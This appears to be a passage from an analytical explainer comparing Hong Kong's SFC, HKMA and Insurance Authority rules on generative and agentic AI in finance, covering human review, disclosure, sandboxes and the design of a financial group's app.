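Reversibility is a sensible test, but it works only if someone notices the mistake. A firm can correct a wrong entry in its records once a routine reconciliation exposes it, but if a monitoring agent wrongly dismisses an alert about market manipulation, the firm may never reopen the case. Firms that give agents this kind of work would benefit from having staff recheck a sample of the dismissed alerts.

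The further guidance that Leung promised will draw on the survey and on trials in a shared AI sandbox. *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that the guidance will be principles-based and will keep humans accountable throughout the workflow. Leung's position on responsibility has not changed since before the circular, when Leung said that the SFC would blame the firm for any misconduct, "not the AI" (Castagnone, *Hong Kong finance sector on the hook to deploy AI responsibly*). Hong Kong's financial secretary, Paul Chan, made the same point about agents at FinTech Week, according to Now財經台.

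### What this changes in the 2024 rule

Leung's speech did not amend the circular, and it contradicts the human-review rule less than it may appear to. The rule concerns output that a firm relays to a user, and it never expressly required a person to approve each search or calculation behind that output. If an agent prepares a recommendation in 40 steps, the firm may leave the steps unreviewed, but someone must still check the recommendation before the client receives it.

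The SFC went a little further when it published the survey, saying that controls should be proportionate to an application's authority and potential impact, and that it would not require a person to approve every output or action. This was already the position for low-risk uses, but it is harder to reconcile with the circular for advice to clients, where firms are expected to review the output. A firm would be unwise to stop reviewing advice because of one general sentence in a press release, particularly as Leung called for stricter safeguards for such advice on the same day.

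The bigger change is in which uses attract strict treatment:

| Use of AI | 2024 circular | Leung, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Back-office work and monitoring | Not named as high-risk | More autonomy if low-impact and reversible |
| Investment advice to clients | High-risk; a person reviews the output | Stricter safeguards |
| Portfolio decisions | Not named; the firm judges the harm to clients | Stricter safeguards |
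| Executing trades | Not named; the firm judges the harm to clients | Stricter safeguards |

A fund manager who uses a model to help choose investments therefore has much less room to argue that the use is low-risk because clients never see the output.

The 2024 rule is also a poor fit for trading, because an order to sell 10,000 shares can't be checked for factual accuracy the way a research note can. Before the order reaches the market, the reviewer needs to know whether the client authorised it, whether it suits the portfolio and whether the size is right. The SFC's statement on the survey describes controls better suited to this. The SFC wants firms to set clear objectives, define which data an AI system may access and which actions it may take, and have effective ways to monitor it and intervene. For instance, a firm could let an agent prepare orders freely but block any above a set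 value until a named employee approves it.

Even for written advice, checking only the final text may miss an error from an earlier step. Suppose an agent reviews a client's portfolio and retrieves last month's holdings by mistake. It might then recommend selling a fund the client has already sold, and the recommendation may still read well. The reviewer can catch this only by seeing which records the agent used and their dates. A firm that relies on human review of agents therefore needs to keep a readable log of what the agents did and give reviewers enough time to consult it. If a client later complains, the log would also help the firm show the SFC that the review was real.

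Leung gave no date for the guidance, and the SFC had apparently not issued it by the end of November 2026. Until it does, a firm that lets an agent advise clients without review is relying on the proportionality clause to justify a use that the SFC has twice singled out for stronger safeguards.

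## How does the circular fit with Hong Kong's policy statement and its rules for banks and insurers?

The SFC's circular carried out one item in a plan that the government had published 15 days earlier. The government's Financial Services and the Treasury Bureau (FSTB) issued that plan, *Policy Statement on Responsible Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Market* (2024), on 28 October 2024. The bureau wanted firms to adopt AI while controlling its risks, which it called a dual-track approach. It cited a 2023 survey by the software company Finastra, in which 38% of Hong Kong's financial institutions had adopted generative AI, compared with 26% worldwide.

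### What the government asked for

Under the policy statement, a financial institution should have an AI governance strategy that directs how it implements and uses AI. It should also take a risk-based approach to buying, using and managing AI systems, with safeguards proportionate to the risks. The bureau did not specify who in the firm should approve the strategy or which uses are the most dangerous, but the SFC did so for licensed corporations two weeks later, in Principle 1 and its definition of high-risk uses.

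The circular and the policy statement list many of the same risks, including hallucination, bias, drift, cyberattacks and dependence on a few suppliers. But the policy statement covers all kinds of AI, so it applies to a fund manager's price-prediction model that the circular does not cover.

The bureau also worried that AI models trained on similar data might cause herding. If 50 fund managers use such models, they may all sell the same shares on the same afternoon. Each manager could comply fully with the SFC's circular and still contribute to the fall in prices, because the circular applies to each firm separately. The bureau's remedy was contingency planning, which helps when a supplier fails but does little to prevent herding.

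Another concern was that small firms might lack the resources to use AI. The bureau encouraged them to try InvestLM, a financial language model from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Firms could run the model on their own computers or the university's, and the university would help them fine-tune it. Under the SFC's circular, fine-tuning counts as model development, so a small broker that accepts this help would take on extra duties.

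FSTB left the detailed rules to each regulator and gave each its own tasks. It considered that existing regulations and guidelines already reflected the risks of AI, and said the regulators would keep them up to date. The SFC was to issue a circular by November 2024 reminding licensed corporations of existing rules and of the opportunities and risks of generative AI. It met the deadline, and the circular went beyond a reminder by setting out four measures for high-risk uses that are much more specific than the Code of Conduct.

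### Banks: the August 2024 circular

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which regulates banks, had issued two circulars on AI in 2019. On 19 August 2024, three months before the SFC issued its circular, the HKMA added *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). This circular covers generative AI that produces images, sound or video as well as text, but only in customer-facing services. At the time, most banks used generative AI internally, for staff chatbots and coding. The HKMA referred banks to its 2019 *High-level Principles on Artificial Intelligence* for managing AI risks in general.

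The HKMA grouped its expectations under four headings:

- **Governance and accountability.** The board and senior management remain accountable for every decision and process that generative AI drives. They must define the scope of each application clearly enough to keep it out of unintended areas, and ensure proper validation.
- **Fairness.** The model should produce objective, consistent, ethical and fair outcomes. To prevent unfair bias, a bank might anonymise some data, train the model on data that represents the population fairly, or have people review the output.
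- **Transparency.** The bank must disclose that it uses generative AI, and explain the purpose and limitations of the model.
- **Data protection.** The bank must protect customer data, comply with privacy law and follow the privacy commissioner's guidance.

The HKMA also expects a human in the loop, particularly in the early stage of a customer-facing application. The SFC's reviewer checks the facts in a high-risk answer, whereas the HKMA wants a person to "retain control in the decision-making process" so that the output is accurate and not misleading. An employee who can correct the wording of a loan refusal but can't stop the refusal would not satisfy the HKMA.

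During the same early stage, banks should, as far as practicable, let customers opt out of generative AI and ask for a person to intervene in its decisions. A bank that cannot offer an opt-out must give customers a way to request a review. The HKMA does not say how long this stage lasts. A bank that launched a chatbot in September 2024 could reasonably argue two years later that the stage was over, but its case would be weaker if it had just replaced the underlying model.

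The two regulators also define hallucination differently. The HKMA includes answers that are incomplete or irrelevant, while the SFC includes those that merely echo the user's opinion. If a chatbot describes a loan correctly but omits the early repayment fee, it has hallucinated by the HKMA's definition. A group that tests its models centrally should check them against both definitions.

Shen's *Hong Kong issues generative AI guidelines to banks to avoid bias*, in the *South China Morning Post*, describes the regulators' guidelines as non-binding. Like the SFC's circular, they are non-binding only in a limited sense, because a bank that ignores them may still have to answer to its supervisor. Raymond Chan, the HKMA's head of enforcement, said the HKMA would never accept a bank's excuse that a machine had caused a failure of internal controls, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability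 in using AI says HKMA* (2026).

### Banks: the October 2026 framework and the paper on agents

By 2025, 75% of the banks the HKMA surveyed had integrated AI into their operations, up from 59% in 2022, according to the HKMA's *Transformation of Hong Kong's Banking Sector under "Fintech 2025"* (2025). Linklaters' *Asia Financial Regulatory Bulletin April 2026* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the HKMA told banks to develop formal long-term business plans for new technologies, including agentic AI.

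On 15 October 2026 the HKMA published a framework called ART, for accountability, resilience and trust. China News Service's *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI* (2026) quotes the HKMA's deputy chief executive, Arthur Yuen, as saying that the framework is meant to give banks a clear basis for developing and deploying AI responsibly. Yuen said banks need clear responsibilities, resilient operations and effective human oversight to use AI without losing public trust. The framework covers banks' use of AI in general, so it is broader than the 2024 circular on customer-facing tools. China News Service does not describe it as replacing that circular, so a bank should assume that both apply.

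In November, bankers were discussing a separate paper, the HKMA's *Discussion Paper on Agentic A.I. Governance in the Banking Sector*. The HKMA's chief executive, Eddie Yue, spoke on 2 November of a discussion paper to collect the industry's views on regulating banks' use of agents, Now財經台 reported. The paper contains the HKMA's preliminary views and creates no new obligations, according to Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable* (2026). Kerry Thornhill, a master's student in Texas, sent that response to the HKMA on 16 November. The October framework was meant to give banks a basis to act on.

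The HKMA paper's proposals include disclosure to customers, human assistance and review, meaningful human oversight, and records that let people trace what an agent did. Lai reported on 25 November that the industry had welcomed the latest HKMA paper, which is almost certainly this one. Banks have good reason to welcome it, since it asks for their opinion and imposes no requirements. Lai's warning about model governance at smaller banks is more informative, because even a small bank needs staff and systems to trace an agent's actions and review disputed decisions.

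Thornhill's response uses an invented case to show how hard it can be to review an agent's decision. A customer with a monthly salary of HK$24,000 and a HK$6,000 retainer applies for a loan that requires HK$30,000 of eligible income. An agent refuses the loan because it mistakes the retainer for transfers between the customer's own accounts. A reviewer reads the statements and the contract, corrects the mistake and withdraws the ground for refusal.

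In a second version, the agent correctly applies a rule that excludes retainers that can be ended with less than 90 days' notice. The customer accepts the facts but asks why the rule counts the whole retainer as zero. The reviewer has no documented reason to give, and checking the sum again would not provide one. Thornhill therefore wants banks to record separately whether a rule was applied correctly and whether anyone has justified the rule itself.

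The case is fictional and no bank has tried the proposal, so it doesn't show that the method works or is cheap. It does show a gap in the 2024 circular, which requires banks to offer a review where there is no opt-out but doesn't specify which questions the reviewer must be able to answer. The SFC's check for factual accuracy wouldn't settle the second dispute either, since the agent got every fact right.

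The HKMA has two further projects. Project SAGE, announced on 2 November, covers the governance and security risks of AI agents that conduct financial transactions, according to Cheng's *Know your agent* (2026). A panel of experts from several sectors will support it, according to Caixin's *香港金管局启动新项目 规管AI代理式金融* (2026). The HKMA is also building a toolkit with the Bank for International Settlements' innovation hub, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the Saudi central bank. Hong Kong China News Agency's *香港金管局參與開發AI工具包* (2026) reports that the toolkit should help banks and regulators judge whether a particular use of AI is reliable, and that Yue hoped to launch it in early 2027. It could help brokers too, because they also have to decide for themselves how accurate a model must be.

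### Insurers: general duties and a framework still to come

Insurers have had the least specific guidance. In 2023 the Insurance Authority, which regulates insurers and their intermediaries, dealt with AI mainly through its general guidelines on cybersecurity and enterprise risk management. For example, an insurer had to treat a faulty pricing model like any other operational risk.

According to FSTB, the Insurance Authority that year outlined the responsibilities of insurers and intermediaries when chatbots fall within regulated insurance activities. It reminded them to treat customers fairly and to enable fully informed decisions. A chatbot that recommends a medical policy without mentioning that the policy excludes existing illnesses would fail on both counts, even if everything it wrote were true.

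The policy statement gave the Insurance Authority two tasks, which were to develop a framework for assessing insurers' resilience to cyberattacks and to survey their use of technology, with a focus on AI. Neither task was to write rules for generative AI.

The Insurance Authority then started its AI Cohort Programme with seven core insurers in August 2025 and had expanded it to ten by June 2026. A regulator can learn from such a programme how insurers use AI, but the many insurers outside it can't learn from it what standard they must meet. In November 2026 the Insurance Authority described an AI governance framework as imminent. It had apparently not published the framework by the end of that month, so two years after the SFC's circular insurers still relied mainly on general duties.

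### The shared sandbox

All three regulators now take part in the same testing scheme. The HKMA and Cyberport, a government-owned technology park, launched the scheme, a sandbox for banks, in August 2024. A sandbox lets firms try a product under a regulator's supervision before they release it widely. This one aims to help banks develop, test and pilot AI, and to give them early feedback from supervisors, according to the HKMA's *Arrangement for Generative A.I. Sandbox* (2024). The HKMA would also use the trials to write guidance and share good practice. Banks also get free computing power, which is useful because checking a model's accuracy and consistency can require running it thousands of times.

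On 5 March 2026 the HKMA, the SFC, the Insurance Authority and the Mandatory Provident Fund Schemes Authority opened the generative AI sandbox to other sectors in their *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2026). They addressed it to banks, licensed corporations, insurers, insurance brokers, pension trustees and payment companies. A broker planning an AI adviser can use the sandbox to get a supervisor's reaction before spending most of the budget, as the SFC wants firms with high-risk plans to do.

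In August 2026 the regulators selected 36 use cases from 30 financial institutions working with 27 technology partners. The use cases cover risk management, fraud prevention and customer experience, according to Cheng (2026) in *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox*. More than 60% of use cases in the second round of the banks' own sandbox had already explored agentic AI, China News Service reported. These agents planned tasks and carried out several steps within authorised limits. HSBC tested a tool that turns text into sign language and another that spots deepfake photographs and altered documents.

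The HKMA reported positive results from that second round, but they are weak evidence about AI in the wider market because the regulator chose the participants and supervised the tests. The sandbox's stated aims do not include exempting anyone from conduct rules, so a broker that runs a trial with real clients should assume that the SFC's circular applies in full unless the SFC agrees otherwise.

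### The regimes compared

The SFC and the HKMA have published enough to compare directly:

| | SFC circular (licensed corporations) | HKMA circular of August 2024 (banks) |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Language models used in regulated activities | Generative AI of any kind in customer-facing services |
| Human review | In high-risk uses, a person checks the facts before the user sees the output | A person keeps control of decisions, particularly in the early stage |
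| Disclosure | Clients learn that they are dealing with AI and that it may be wrong; in high-risk uses, at every interaction | Customers learn of the use, purpose and limitations of the AI; no set frequency |
| Opt-out or review for the customer | None specified | Opt-out in the early stage where practicable; otherwise a review on request |
| Notification | Existing duty to report significant changes in the business | None specified |

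The SFC is stricter before the customer receives an answer, and the HKMA gives the customer more power afterwards. This is partly because the firms they regulate do different work. An investor who buys an unsuitable fund may lose money before anyone can review the advice, whereas a bank can often reverse a wrong loan refusal. But banks also sell funds, and for those sales the SFC's approach would protect customers better.

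On notification, the difference is smaller than it looks, because a bank may have reporting duties elsewhere that the HKMA's circular does not mention.

Insurers' duty to enable fully informed decisions suggests that they should make disclosures, and their duty to treat customers fairly suggests that a customer should be able to reach a person. Neither principle specifies when a human must review an answer or how often a notice must appear, though the planned framework may do so.

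### What a financial group would face

A group that owns a bank, a broker and an insurer might want one AI assistant in one app. The same customer could then ask it about a mortgage, a bond fund and a critical illness policy.

The bank must disclose that AI is answering the mortgage question and, if the assistant is new, offer a way to opt out or ask for a review. The insurer must treat customers fairly and explain the policy well enough for them to make an informed decision.

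The bond fund is harder because the rules depend on which company recommends it. If the broker does, the SFC's circular requires a person to check the recommendation before the customer sees it. The circular does not apply directly to the bank, so the bank has more freedom over how to supervise the model. The fund must be suitable either way, because the SFC's Code of Conduct also covers the bank's securities business. The group should not move the advice to the bank to exploit this difference, since a regulator would probably ask why the same customer got less protection for the same question.

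The group could give every customer the same basic protections: a permanent AI notice, a plain account of what the assistant can't do and a button that reaches a person. The app would then send any request for investment advice to a separate queue, where a licensed adviser reviews the answer. This would be cheaper than applying the strictest rule everywhere, which would require employees to approve answers about branch opening hours.

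That design depends on the app recognising such requests. "Should I leave this money in my savings account?" may be a banking question or the start of an investment recommendation. The group should therefore test the app's sorting of requests as carefully as its answers. This would also help the bank meet the HKMA's demand that it keep generative AI out of unintended areas.

One central team can run most of the tests, but each company needs to approve the results separately. The broker stays responsible for its own compliance, and the HKMA holds the bank's board accountable. The insurer should keep its approval under review because the Insurance Authority's framework could change its duties soon after the launch.
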